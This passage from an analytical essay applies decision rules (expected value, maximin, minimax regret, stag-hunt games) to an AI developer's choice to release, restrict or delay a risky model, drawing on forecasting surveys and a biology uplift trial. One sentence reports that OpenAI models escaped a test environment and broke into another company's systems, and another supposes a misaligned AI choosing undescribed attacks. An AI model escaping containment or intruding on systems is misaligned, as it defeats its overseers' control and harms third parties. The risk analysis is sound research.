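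Sunstein and Elster accept that people can always name a figure, but say that it may not rest on evidence. Dominitz and Manski make a similar complaint about research in general, using the phrase "incredible certitude" for firm belief without a credible foundation. Under Manski's law of decreasing credibility, stronger assumptions make an inference less credible, so a researcher who adds assumptions to get a sharper answer has less reason to trust it. Dominitz and Manski argue that Bayesians, who represent uncertainty by spreading probability over many possibilities, face the same problem because they have to choose their starting probabilities, often with little credible basis.

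Bayesians can appeal to Savage's axioms, but they can also argue more simply that a rough estimate is better than none. A company that refuses to estimate the danger has no way to treat a model that alarmed its testers differently from one that barely worried them. Dominitz and Manski accept part of this, since they suggest the word "nihilist" for someone who disregards credible information when making decisions. Both sides therefore want the company to use what it knows, but they disagree about whether that knowledge can justify a single probability.

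Manski instead proposes working out what range the data allow, then narrowing it only with assumptions that people find believable. Suppose a company looks back at ten earlier models with similar test results. Developers released seven, and two of the seven helped attackers more than defenders. They withheld the other three, so nobody knows what they would have done. The share of dangerous models is 20% if none of the three was dangerous and 50% if all of them were. A longer list wouldn't narrow that 30-point gap if developers kept withholding three models in ten.

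If the company assumes that the withheld models were as dangerous as the released ones, it gets a single estimate of two in seven, or about 29%, and expected value selects Release in the AI table. But developers probably withheld those three because they looked more dangerous. If the company assumes only that the withheld models were at least as dangerous on average, the estimate ranges from 29% to 50%, and expected value selects Release at the low end and Restrict at the high end. Even this range applies to the next model only if it resembles the other ten.

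### What experts and forecasters estimate

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026. It asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with proven records of accurate forecasting) how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years. These were the median answers from the experts:

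| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Forecasters disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a much deadlier one occurred. They thought smaller disasters were much more likely than one that deadly. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the public said 35%.

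Another panel gave higher estimates, but its threshold for catastrophe was much lower than the death of a tenth of humanity. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), experts put the chance of catastrophe above 5% for all 24 risks they assessed, and above 10% for 18 of them if nobody acted to reduce the risks over the next five years. The study counted a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses or a global collapse of democracy as a catastrophe.

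Those risks are also hard to combine. If 24 independent risks each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 71%. If the same event would set off all of them, the chance would be only 5%.

In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Each researcher saw one of three versions of the question, and the median answer to each version was 5% or 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey's framing. The similar medians suggest that small changes in wording didn't matter much, but they don't fully address the criticism, because all three versions asked about the same extreme outcome.

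These figures cover every AI system that anyone might build over years or decades, so none of them is the p in the AI table, which the company needs for one model. Even if the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is 10%, this model could add almost nothing to the danger or a lot.

The estimates also depend on how people expect companies and governments to behave. Someone confident that developers will withhold the most dangerous models may give a low estimate of the chance of catastrophe. A developer that cited this estimate as a reason to release such a model would undermine the assumption behind the estimate.

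### Why catastrophes give forecasters little feedback

People can check a weather forecaster's record because it rains often. They need many events rated at 10% to see whether about 10% of them happen, and global catastrophes are too rare for that check.

If no catastrophe happens by 2030, that result will hardly distinguish between the experts' forecasts. Someone who gave catastrophe a 1% chance will have assigned 99% to the correct outcome, and someone who gave it a 0.08% chance will have assigned 99.92%, although the first estimate of the risk is more than ten times the second.

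Years without a catastrophe are slow to reveal which estimate of the risk is more accurate. Suppose one adviser puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1% and another at 0.1%, and the board initially finds them equally credible. After ten years without a catastrophe, the board should be only about 52% confident in the lower figure. It would need more than 300 years without one to become 95% confident. A developer would need about 300 comparable releases without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that the chance per release was below 1%. But new models tend to be more capable than old ones, so the releases wouldn't be comparable.

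Forecasters do have a record on shorter-term questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on risks to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers, and the two groups had been about equally accurate overall, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. That gives a board no clear reason to prefer either group's long-range estimates. The tournament also covered nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, so the overall result doesn't measure accuracy on AI alone.

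Evidence from social science is more encouraging. *Forecasting Social Science* analyses 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but the average forecast was still a good guide to the actual effect. A board could correct for a consistent error if it could estimate the size of the error by comparing past forecasts with results, as is possible in social science. It has no such results for AI catastrophes.

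### A trial with beginners in a laboratory

Researchers can measure some parts of the danger directly. One worry is that language models will help untrained people make biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models helped beginners with laboratory tasks like those involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence.

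The trial ran for eight weeks between June and August 2025, with 153 participants who had little or no laboratory experience. They worked without human guidance in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Five people in the internet-only group (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with four in the group with models (5.2%).

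With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After seeing the results, they pooled data from all five tasks and estimated that the models multiplied a beginner's chance of completing a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have made success less likely or more than twice as likely. The group with models did better at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked, which suggests some benefit. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

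The company has to define "dangerous" before it can turn this result into a probability of danger. If a model is dangerous whenever it helps beginners at all, the trial gives a probability of about 86%, and expected value selects Delay in the AI table. If a model is dangerous only when it at least doubles their chance of success, the probability is about 13%, and expected value selects Release. (The 13% assumes a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which fits the published interval well.) The payoffs should change with the definition too, because a slight improvement does less harm than a large one. Two advisers who accept the same trial could therefore report very different probabilities only because they define "dangerous" differently.

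Forecasters had expected a much larger effect. In a companion study, superforecasters and subject experts predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would complete the core sequence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the range of their biological risk estimates narrowed notably after they saw the results and each other's forecasts. They also predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold improvement.

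This is some of the best evidence that research can reduce disagreement about an unprecedented harm. But forecasters can agree and still be wrong, and those who see each other's forecasts may partly be copying one another. Nobody has been able to test the predicted link between a fivefold improvement and a doubled risk of an outbreak.

The models in the trial date from mid-2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones, so the trial could understate the danger from newer models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because people may get better at using models and combine them with other tools. But the trial also gave participants a laboratory and materials. An attacker would have to obtain these, which could stop many beginners.

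### Combining scenarios with estimates

Researchers can't run trials of most disasters. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) suggest that one team write detailed stories about possible AI catastrophes and that insurance underwriters then estimate how likely and how costly each one would be. The US government already does something similar for terrorism. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta, specifying the street corner, the size of the bomb and the wind direction.

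The proposed process works like this:

1. An agency writes a scenario that explains who does what and how the harm follows.
2. Underwriters estimate its probability over a given period and the losses if it happens.
3. They also update their estimates for disasters that have really occurred.
4. The agency combines the figures, publishes them with the scenario and starts another round.

In the simplest case, the expected yearly loss from a scenario is its yearly frequency multiplied by its average cost. A disaster that happened once a century and cost $50 billion would have an expected loss of $500 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues compare this estimate with that of an analyst who relies on past events and might notice an imagined risk only by chance. An analyst with a 40% chance of noticing this risk would underestimate the expected loss by an average of $300 million a year.

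That comparison uses the underwriters' estimate as the standard. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that without an observed catastrophe there is "no reality check". When they add errors to the model, they assume that overestimates and underestimates of the losses cancel out on average. If underwriters all made the same mistake, such as assuming that hospitals could restore their systems in a day, more rounds wouldn't correct it.

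Keeping the writers and the underwriters separate is probably the most useful part of the proposal. A writer who has spent weeks describing a disaster may come to think it likely, while an underwriter who did not write the story can give it a very low probability. The separation reduces exaggerated fears only if the underwriters are good at recognising implausible disasters. Carpenter and colleagues find that if the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, the process could lead a regulator to ban or delay a technology without good reason, especially in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to balance an inflated one.

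Publishing the scenarios also has risks. Criminals could learn from them, and a misaligned AI system (one pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) might choose a kind of attack that nobody had described. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios private, although this would make it harder for outsiders to check the estimates.

The process would at least make people state the assumptions behind a number. An AI company could learn that two underwriters disagree because one expects a software flaw to be fixed in a week and the other in a year. The company could then investigate how long repairs usually take. But until some forecasts have been compared with real events, it would be safer to ask each underwriter for a range than for a single figure.

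### Using a range of probabilities

Maxmin expected utility is the best-known rule for this situation. It judges each option by its lowest expected utility over such a range of probabilities. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave it an axiomatic basis in 1989.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms relax the independence condition that separates minimax regret from maximin. Under their version, a person's preference between two options must stay the same when each is replaced by a coin toss between it and a third option, but only if the third option has the same outcome in every scenario and so can't act as a hedge. They also assume that mixing two equally good options never makes the person worse off. Someone who accepts these conditions and a few more standard ones will choose as if using a set of probabilities and judging each option by whichever is least favourable to it.

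In the AI table, the lowest figures always occur at the upper end of the range:

| Range for p | Release | Restrict | Delay | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.3 | 40 | 30 | −3 | Release |
| 0.05 to 0.5 | 0 | 10 | −5 | Restrict |
| 0.05 to 0.8 | −60 | −20 | −8 | Delay |

With these payoffs, the rule gives the same answer as an expected value calculation that uses the highest probability in the range. The lower end has no effect, so ranges of 1% to 80% and 79% to 80% both lead to Delay, even though advisers are deeply divided in the first case and almost agree in the second.

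The lower end of the probability range can matter if delaying a harmless model also does damage. Suppose Delay scored −30 instead of 0 in the harmless scenario, perhaps because criminals attacked hospitals through flaws the model would have found. With a range from 0.05 to 0.8, Delay's lowest expected score would be −29, at a probability of 0.05, and the rule would select Restrict. If new evidence raised the lower end to 0.6, Delay's lowest expected score would rise to −18 and the rule would select Delay.

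In the original table, people who disagree about the choice will argue about the upper end of the range of estimates. If the company has to consider every adviser's estimate, one adviser who says 80% can force a delay even if nineteen others say 10%. If the company chooses the advisers, it can keep the upper end below 40% by leaving out the worried ones. A regulator could appoint the panel and decide in advance how to treat extreme estimates, for example by discarding the highest and lowest tenth. That would make manipulation harder, but it could discard the estimate of the one adviser who had noticed a real danger.

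### What would settle the disagreement

Evidence could settle a decision by moving every credible estimate to one side of a switching point, such as the 40% at which expected value switches from Release to Restrict in the AI table. A larger biology trial with current models might do this for one kind of danger. If 6.6% of beginners succeeded without a model, as in the 2025 trial, researchers would need roughly 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. The company would still have to judge how much a doubling mattered to real attackers.

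A record of accurate forecasts would help with more decisions. Forecasters could regularly predict whether new models will pass specific tests of dangerous ability, how many attacks will follow a release and how much damage those attacks will do. Some suitable forecasts already exist. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2026, the median expert in the 2026 survey expected $25 billion if AI progress was slow and $31 billion if it was rapid. The FBI's reports will show how close those forecasts were, although losses can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI.

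Forecasters would need a much longer track record for rare harms. If events they rate at 10% really happen 20% of the time, a hundred forecasts would usually expose the error, because about 20 events would occur instead of 10. If events they rate at 1% really happen 2% of the time, exposing the error would take about a thousand forecasts. Even then, success at predicting ordinary cyberattacks might not carry over to an unprecedented disaster, so a good record would justify more trust in p for a hosted security tool than for a model that might help someone start a pandemic.

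## How the list of scenarios and options changes the answer

A board whose advisers don't trust any figure for p may prefer maximin or minimax regret, because neither rule needs one. But both rules' answers depend heavily on which scenarios and options are in the table, and adding a single scenario or option can reverse them.

### An option that nobody takes

Suppose the company adds a fourth option to the AI table, which is to publish the model's weights. This is worth 180 if the capability is harmless, because anyone can build on the model, and −300 if it is dangerous, because the company can't recall the copies. The regrets become:

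| | Regret if harmless | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish weights | 0 | 290 | 290 |
| Release | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Restrict | 120 | 30 | 120 |
| Delay | 180 | 0 | 180 |

Publishing comes last by a wide margin, so a company using minimax regret would never do it. Yet adding it to the list changes the rule's choice from Restrict to Release, even though nobody has learned anything new about the model and the payoffs for Release and Restrict are the same as before. Publishing raises the best harmless payoff from 100 to 180, which adds 80 to the regret of each of the other three options in that column. Release's regret there rises from 0 to 80, so its largest regret is still 90. Restrict's largest regret rises from 40 to 120.

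Maximin would still select Delay, and equal weights would still select Restrict. An expected-value maximiser would publish the model weights if the chance of danger were below about 29%, but adding that option wouldn't change how they ranked the other three.

The −300 hardly affects the switch. Restrict loses its lead once publishing is worth more than 150 in the harmless scenario, as long as publishing a dangerous model does more damage than releasing it. A manager who wants a release therefore only has to convince the board that open weights would bring enormous benefits. The company isn't going to publish the weights, so that claim will never be tested.

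Anderson and Zachary prove that adding a new option with suitable payoffs can make minimax regret select any existing option that is the sole best in at least one scenario. In the AI table, that includes Delay. A worried adviser could propose an emergency programme in which the company stopped all other work to repair hospital software. The programme would score −150 if the capability is harmless and 100 if it is dangerous. The largest regrets would then be 200 for Release, 140 for Restrict, 110 for Delay and 250 for the programme, so the rule would select Delay.

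Reversals can be more drastic in larger tables. *Decision-making under ignorance* (Cordone, 2024) gives an example with four options, one of which costs 3 in every scenario and is joint last under minimax regret. Adding a fifth option moves that option to first place and the previous winner to joint last.

### Chernoff's objection and Milnor's result

In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret on these grounds, as slides from cemmap, a British economics research centre, recount. The condition it breaks is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it requires that adding an option never change the ranking of the existing ones. Chernoff's own axioms led him to equal weights. He disliked that result and later recalled holding it back for a few years in the hope that time would resolve the problem. (Hurwicz, whose rule is very different, credited an earlier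 paper of Chernoff's as the source of his axioms, according to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*.)

Milnor studied the rules together in work that he circulated in 1951 and published in 1954, and found that none of them could meet every condition that seems reasonable. Cordone's version of the result has seven conditions. The main rules all meet four of them, such as ignoring the labels on scenarios, and each fails one of the other three:

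| Rule | Adding an option leaves the other rankings alone | Duplicating a scenario changes nothing | Making one scenario equally worse for every option changes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hurwicz | Yes | Yes | No |
| Equal weights | Yes | No | Yes |
| Minimax regret | No | Yes | Yes |

If labels don't matter and neither does splitting a scenario, an option that pays 0, 1, 1 ranks level with one that pays 0, 0, 1. The two differ only by one point in the second scenario. If adding the same amount to every option's payoff in a scenario doesn't matter either, then a one-point gain in any one scenario never matters, whatever the other payoffs are. So 0, 0, 0 ranks level with 1, 0, 0, which ranks level with 1, 1, 0, which ranks level with 1, 1, 1, even though 1, 1, 1 is better than 0, 0, 0 in every scenario.

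That argument combines comparisons from different tables, which works only if adding options doesn't change how the existing ones rank. It doesn't apply to minimax regret, because under that rule a new option can change those rankings. It doesn't apply to expected value either, because the scenarios' labels can matter. An analyst can give a scenario called "dangerous" its own probability, then divide that probability when splitting the scenario.

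Combining the regrets in some other way doesn't help much. Anderson and Zachary prove that if a rule scores options by a continuous function of their regrets, never rewards extra regret and satisfies Chernoff's condition, it amounts to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, found that an iterated form of minimax regret has eight desirable properties that no common rule has all of, but only in decision problems that meet some further conditions.

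### Comparing plans two at a time

Minimax regret can also go round in circles. When a company compares only two plans, the rule favours the one whose biggest advantage in any scenario is larger. Suppose it has three plans for restricting the model, and doesn't know which sector is most exposed to attack:

| | Banks most exposed | Hospitals most exposed | Power grids most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
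| Plan A | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Plan B | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Plan C | 10 | 0 | 20 |

A beats B, because A is 20 points better if banks are most exposed and B is never more than 10 points better. B beats C and C beats A for the same reason. A board that eliminated plans two at a time would end up with whichever plan it considered last, so the person who wrote the agenda could pick the winner. If the board compares all three at once, the three plans tie. Such cycles need at least three scenarios, because with two, comparing plans in pairs always favors the same plan as averaging the scenarios with equal weights.

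Under both minimax regret and maximin, the answer can also depend on whether the company makes two decisions together or separately. In an example from Anderson and Zachary, going ahead with a project causes a loss of 3 in one scenario, and not going ahead causes a loss of 4 in another. Suppose the projects are two functions of a model that the company could unlock. If it decides about each function separately, it unlocks both, since 3 is less than 4. If it decides about them together, unlocking both causes a loss of 6 in the first scenario, unlocking neither causes a loss of 8 in the second, and unlocking one causes a loss of at most 4. It therefore unlocks only one, even though the losses are the same for both functions.

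### What the company could have achieved

Defenders of minimax regret reply that a longer list of options does change the decision, because it changes what the company could have achieved. The computer scientists Chu and Halpern note in *Great Expectations. Part II* that an option's largest regret is the most someone who chose it could gain by learning the true scenario and switching. For Restrict, that limit seemed to be 40 points, but it was really 120 if the company could have published the weights all along.

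This reply will appeal to people who judge a rule more by its results than by whether its choices are consistent across different decision tables. *Credible Planning under Uncertainty* draws roughly this contrast between consequentialist and axiomatic decision theory.

The reply explains why Restrict's figure went up, but it is less convincing as a reason to switch to Release. If the model proves harmless, Release also falls short of publishing, by 80 points. Choosing Release over Restrict still gains 40 points in the harmless scenario and loses 60 in the dangerous one, as before. A board that would never publish the weights has little reason to care how far its choice falls short of publishing them. The reply is much stronger if the board is seriously considering publication, because critics could then fairly complain that Restrict fell 120 points short of publishing a harmless model.

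Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring regret against the median payoff in each scenario instead of the best one, which makes it harder for one extreme option to change the result. With four options in the AI table, the medians are 80 and −70. Restrict falls at most 20 points below the median and Release at most 30, so the rule selects Restrict, even if publishing a harmless model were worth a million points. Several extreme options can still change the result. If someone adds a second, nearly identical plan for publishing the weights, the medians become 100 and −100 and the rule selects Release.

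### A scenario in which restricted access leaks

Adding a scenario can be just as disruptive. For the original three options, a new scenario might be that the capability is dangerous and restricted access leaks, perhaps because a vetted customer sells its login details. Restriction would then do as much harm as release, giving payoffs of −100 for Release, −100 for Restrict and −10 for Delay.

The new scenario raises Restrict's largest regret from 40 to 90, which ties it with Release. Delay's is still 100. The rule would select Release if a leak did one point more damage than an open release, and Restrict if it did one point less. A board could break the tie by comparing the second-largest regrets, which are 90 for Release and 40 for Restrict, but if the leak were slightly worse, the tie would no longer exist and the rule would select Release.

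Releasing a model to everyone because restrictions might fail would be strange. The rule allows this because it gives the leak as much weight as any other scenario, however good the company's security is. Moving one percentage point of probability from the ordinary dangerous scenario to the leak would lower Restrict's expected value by only 0.6 points.

The same column affects other rules differently. With equal weights, the averages are now about −33 for Release, −27 for Restrict and −7 for Delay, so the choice changes from Restrict to Delay. A company with a floor of −50 would also switch to Delay, the only option that still meets the floor in every scenario.

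### How few scenarios decide the answer

Companies often have to set a quantity, such as the share of users to admit, instead of choosing from a short list. Anderson and Zachary prove that with n quantities to set, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the answer, under both maximin and minimax regret. (They assume, roughly, that a setting between two others is never worse than both of them in any scenario, and that there is a single best answer.)

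If the company is choosing only what share of users to admit, two scenarios fix the answer, as the two extreme ones did for British electricity capacity. At the best share, admitting more users must make things worse in one scenario and admitting fewer must make things worse in another, since otherwise the company could improve on it. If the company also has to decide how long to monitor each user, three scenarios are enough to block every improvement, so a table with a hundred scenarios may look thorough even though 97 of them have no effect on the answer.

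So anyone who wants to influence the result can ignore most of the list. When the company could admit any share of its users, the harmless and dangerous scenarios led to a share of about 0.53. Adding twenty milder scenarios wouldn't change that, but adding one in which full access was worth 300 would raise it to about 0.77. Adding one in which full access lost 300 would instead lower it to about 0.26.

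The limit of n + 1 doesn't apply to yes-or-no decisions. Anderson and Zachary describe a planner who uses minimax regret to decide which of three possible projects to fund, given five scenarios, and funds none. Leaving out any one scenario changes the decision, and each omission leads to a different set of projects. Because more scenarios affect the decision, people also have more opportunities to change the outcome.

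Firms can exploit the list of options as well. In another of their examples, the planner would fund projects X and Y, but funds only Y if someone also proposes Z. A competitor could therefore block X by proposing Z, even though the planner never funds Z. An AI developer that submitted several release plans to a regulator could try something similar.

As a remedy, Anderson and Zachary recommend that the planner pick a few core scenarios, attach more extreme versions to each, and assume that each extreme version is less likely than its core. The planner then finds the worst average regret that these assumptions allow. At most n + 1 core scenarios still determine the answer, but their extreme versions also count, so the answer depends on more of the list.

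In the AI table, the company could treat the leak as an extreme version of the dangerous scenario. At worst, the two are then equally likely, and Restrict's average regret across them is 60, halfway between 30 and 90. Release's regret is still 90 and Delay's is 100, so the rule selects Restrict. To overturn this result, someone would have to claim that a leak would score below −160, rather than below −100 as before. The remedy makes exaggeration harder but doesn't prevent it, and it requires the company to make at least some judgements about likelihood.

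### Which threats are realistic enough

Gardiner excluded far-fetched scenarios by admitting only realistic threats. Sunstein similarly reads even the strong precautionary principle as requiring some scientific plausibility, since nobody thinks it is enough that "someone, somewhere" takes a risk seriously. But he calls this threshold minimal, and neither his condition nor Gardiner's is precise enough to settle a hard case.

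Precedent would settle whether some scenarios belong in the table. OpenAI's models have already escaped from a test environment and broken into another company's systems, so a scenario in which an unreleased model does harm clearly belongs. But a company that required a precedent for every scenario would exclude every new kind of disaster. For those, it could ask for a plausible account of how the harm would happen, like the qualitative case that Phillips-Robins wants from agencies.

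The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible outcome is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospitals accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real heart attack is so harmful, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price therefore thinks that people who dismiss the risk of extinction from AI have a much heavier burden of proof than people who raise it. He criticises a 2023 editorial in *Nature* for calling such concerns fearmongering without comparable expertise behind it.

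Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster seals, had warned six months earlier that the seals might fail. The night before the launch, they argued for hours that it was too cold. Their managers recommended a delay, then overruled them after NASA officials objected. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman estimated it at about 1 in 100. Price concludes that people should expect experts on new risks to bring unwelcome news, and should disregard attacks on the experts' motives unless these bear on their credibility.

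He also suggests a very crude ceiling for the risk from AI that could threaten the species, taken from commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. No AI forecast is anywhere near precise enough to show that a model meets that standard, and it isn't obvious what in AI would correspond to a flight.

The principle is a sensible test for admitting scenarios, but it reintroduces probability. A board could, for example, leave out any scenario whose probability times its loss is less than 1 point. A loss of 100 points would then need at least a 1% chance to be included, and a loss of a million points would need only a one-in-a-million chance. The board could often apply this test with rough estimates.

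A low bar for including scenarios is a problem when a company then uses minimax regret, because a one-in-a-million scenario included for its huge stakes can determine the answer. Price is writing about which risks deserve attention, not how to choose between options, so he isn't committed to this combination. Low bars work better with rules that account for likelihood.

In some scenarios, such as an extinction that happens whatever the company does, every possible payoff is lower than every possible payoff in the other scenarios. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) shows that Milnor's axioms for maximin don't require a decision-maker to focus on these scenarios. In the paper's example, one option gives 0 in a bad scenario and 20 in a good one, while another gives 1 and 10. Maximin selects the second option because its lowest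 payoff is 1 rather than 0. But if every possible payoff in the bad scenario is below every possible payoff in the good one, ignoring the bad scenario and selecting the first option is also consistent with the same axioms. This is because the only axiom that involves comparing payoffs across scenarios is the one about labels, and it doesn't apply when the ranges of payoffs don't overlap.

Minimax regret has a similar gap. A company could not use either result to justify ignoring an extinction that its own release could cause, because Delay would have an ordinary payoff in that scenario and the ranges would overlap.

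### Worst cases on both sides

Sunstein argues that strong precaution seems workable only when some of a decision's effects are "on screen" and others aren't. For example, the deaths that slow drug approval causes are easy to overlook. Many people also believe that blocking genetically modified food could cause many deaths, with a small chance of far more, by depriving poor countries of cheaper and healthier crops.

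Sunstein suggests that people overlook harms like these because they dislike losses more than they like equal gains, notice dangers that come easily to mind, and tend to assume that nature is safe and new technology isn't. A supporter of precaution can answer that officials also neglect distant dangers and are often too optimistic. Sunstein accepts that this is sometimes true, but points out that the people who would benefit from a technology may be just as easy to neglect.

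The same thing can happen with an AI system that might speed up medical research and might also help someone start a pandemic. Suppose the pandemic scenario scores −10,000 for Release, −5,000 for Restrict and −10 for Delay, and a cure scenario scores 10,000, 5,000 and 0. Adding one or both to the original AI table gives these largest regrets:

| Added to the table | Release | Restrict | Delay | Choice |
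|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90 | 40 | 100 | Restrict |
| Pandemic only | 9,990 | 4,990 | 100 | Delay |
| Cure only | 90 | 5,000 | 10,000 | Release |
| Both | 9,990 | 5,000 | 10,000 | Restrict |

Whoever decides which of the two scenarios counts as realistic largely determines the decision. Including both doesn't remove the problem, because the result then depends on the exact size of two very speculative numbers.

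Maximin's choice can depend on how a scenario is described. With only the cure scenario added, maximin selects Delay, because the cure is scored as a benefit and the rule compares only the worst outcomes. But an analyst could describe the same facts as deaths that a faster cure would have prevented, and score the scenario 0 for Release, −5,000 for Restrict and −10,000 for Delay. The differences between the options are the same, but maximin now selects Release. Minimax regret selects the same option under both descriptions, which is an advantage in arguments about delayed medicine.

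### What a fair procedure would require

For a fair comparison, the company should list everything it could lawfully and practically do before anyone estimates the payoffs, then repeat the calculation with each losing option removed. If removing publication changes the choice, the board will know that its decision between Release and Restrict depends on an option it doesn't intend to take, and it can compare Release and Restrict directly.

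People who favour release and people who favour delay should both be able to nominate scenarios, and both should be held to the same standard of evidence. Someone who nominates a pandemic scenario should explain what this model adds to what an attacker could already do. Someone who nominates a cure should explain how much later it would arrive if the company delayed release. If the delay postponed a treatment by three months, the scenario should include three months of deaths, not every future death from the disease.

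*Dark Speculation* separates writers from underwriters, and the people who estimate the payoffs should likewise not be the ones who nominated the scenarios. Ideally, the estimators would also have no stake in the launch. Price's advice about unwelcome experts applies to both sides. A warning is no weaker when it comes from an engineer and threatens a launch date, or when it comes from a doctor worried about delay and happens to suit the company's sales department.

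The company should also rerun the analysis without each scenario in turn and publish which ones determine the result, so that outsiders can concentrate on those. This check is needed even with thousands of simulated futures, because two or three of them may still determine the result if the company minimises the largest regret. If a scenario that determines the result is extreme, the company should at least say whether it is less likely than the others. Advisers who can't agree on the chance of a leak may still agree that the restrictions are more likely to hold than to fail.

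## What holding back achieves when rivals continue

A fair list of scenarios for the AI table would include one in which a rival is about to release the same capability, so attackers will have the tool whatever the company does. Suppose Delay scores −120 in that scenario, because defenders have nothing comparable when the attacks begin. Restrict scores −30, because vetted defenders can prepare. Release scores −50, because it reaches more defenders but also gives attackers a second tool.

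| | Harmless | Dangerous | Rival releases first | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | −100 | −50 | −100 | 90 |
| Restrict | 60 | −40 | −30 | −40 | 40 |
| Delay | 0 | −10 | −120 | −120 | 100 |

Maximin selected Delay in the original table and now selects Restrict. It switches as soon as Delay's payoff in the new column drops below −40, however unlikely the rival's release is. Minimax regret still selects Restrict, because the regrets in the new column (20, 0 and 90) don't exceed the largest regret each option already had.

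Restrict has a higher expected value than Delay if the chance of a rival release is above 25%, even when the capability is otherwise certain to be dangerous.

In this table, a rival's release is a reason to avoid Delay but not to prefer Release to Restrict, which still scores 20 points higher in that column. So the common argument for releasing a model, that somebody else will anyway, holds here only if the restrictions shut out so many defenders that Restrict scores below −50.

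The new column also treats the rival's decision as fixed, which is reasonable if the rival has already set a date. But a rival that is watching the company may base its decision partly on what it sees. Its release is then not a state of nature, and the company needs game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose.

### Two developers who can each hold back

Suppose two developers have the same dangerous capability, and each must decide whether to hold it back. These are the invented payoffs to one of them, on a new scale, and the other faces the same payoffs:

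| | The other holds back | The other releases |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | −5 |
| Release | 2 | −2 |

If both hold back, each gets 3. Switching to release would give a developer only 2, so holding back together is stable. Releasing together is also stable, because a developer that held back alone would drop from −2 to −5. Game theorists call this an assurance game or stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare.

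Maximin tells each developer to release, since the worst result of releasing is −2 and the worst result of holding back is −5. Minimax regret gives the same advice. A developer that holds back while the other releases does 3 points worse than it could have done, while one that releases when the other would have held back does only 1 point worse. (If the developer could randomise, minimax regret would have it hold back one time in four.)

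Both rules guard against the other developer's defection. But if both developers follow either rule, both defect and get −2 each, when they could have had 3 each.

Expected value does better only if the developers trust each other a lot. Holding back has the higher expected payoff for a developer who thinks the other is more than 75% likely to hold back too. Two developers who each put that chance at 70% would both release, even though each wanted to hold back and thought the other probably would.

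But if releasing alone yields 4 instead of 2, perhaps because the first developer to release wins most of the customers, then releasing is better whatever the other developer does. Even complete trust between them would not change this. Someone would have to penalise release or reward restraint.

A central question is therefore which of the two games AI developers are playing, and there is some evidence for the more hopeful answer. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues report in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that Elon Musk has indicated he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. They describe developers who fear catastrophe as stuck in a collective action problem. Someone who would stop if everyone else did is playing the first game. But executives have an obvious reason to describe themselves this way, and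 doing so commits them to nothing until the others stop.

### What verification changes

If a developer could be certain that the other was holding back, it would have only one column to consider, and it would hold back too under every rule. Real verification does not give that certainty, but it can warn a developer that a rival is preparing to release a model, which is much harder to see than the release itself. A developer that finds out only on the day of the release has no time to react.

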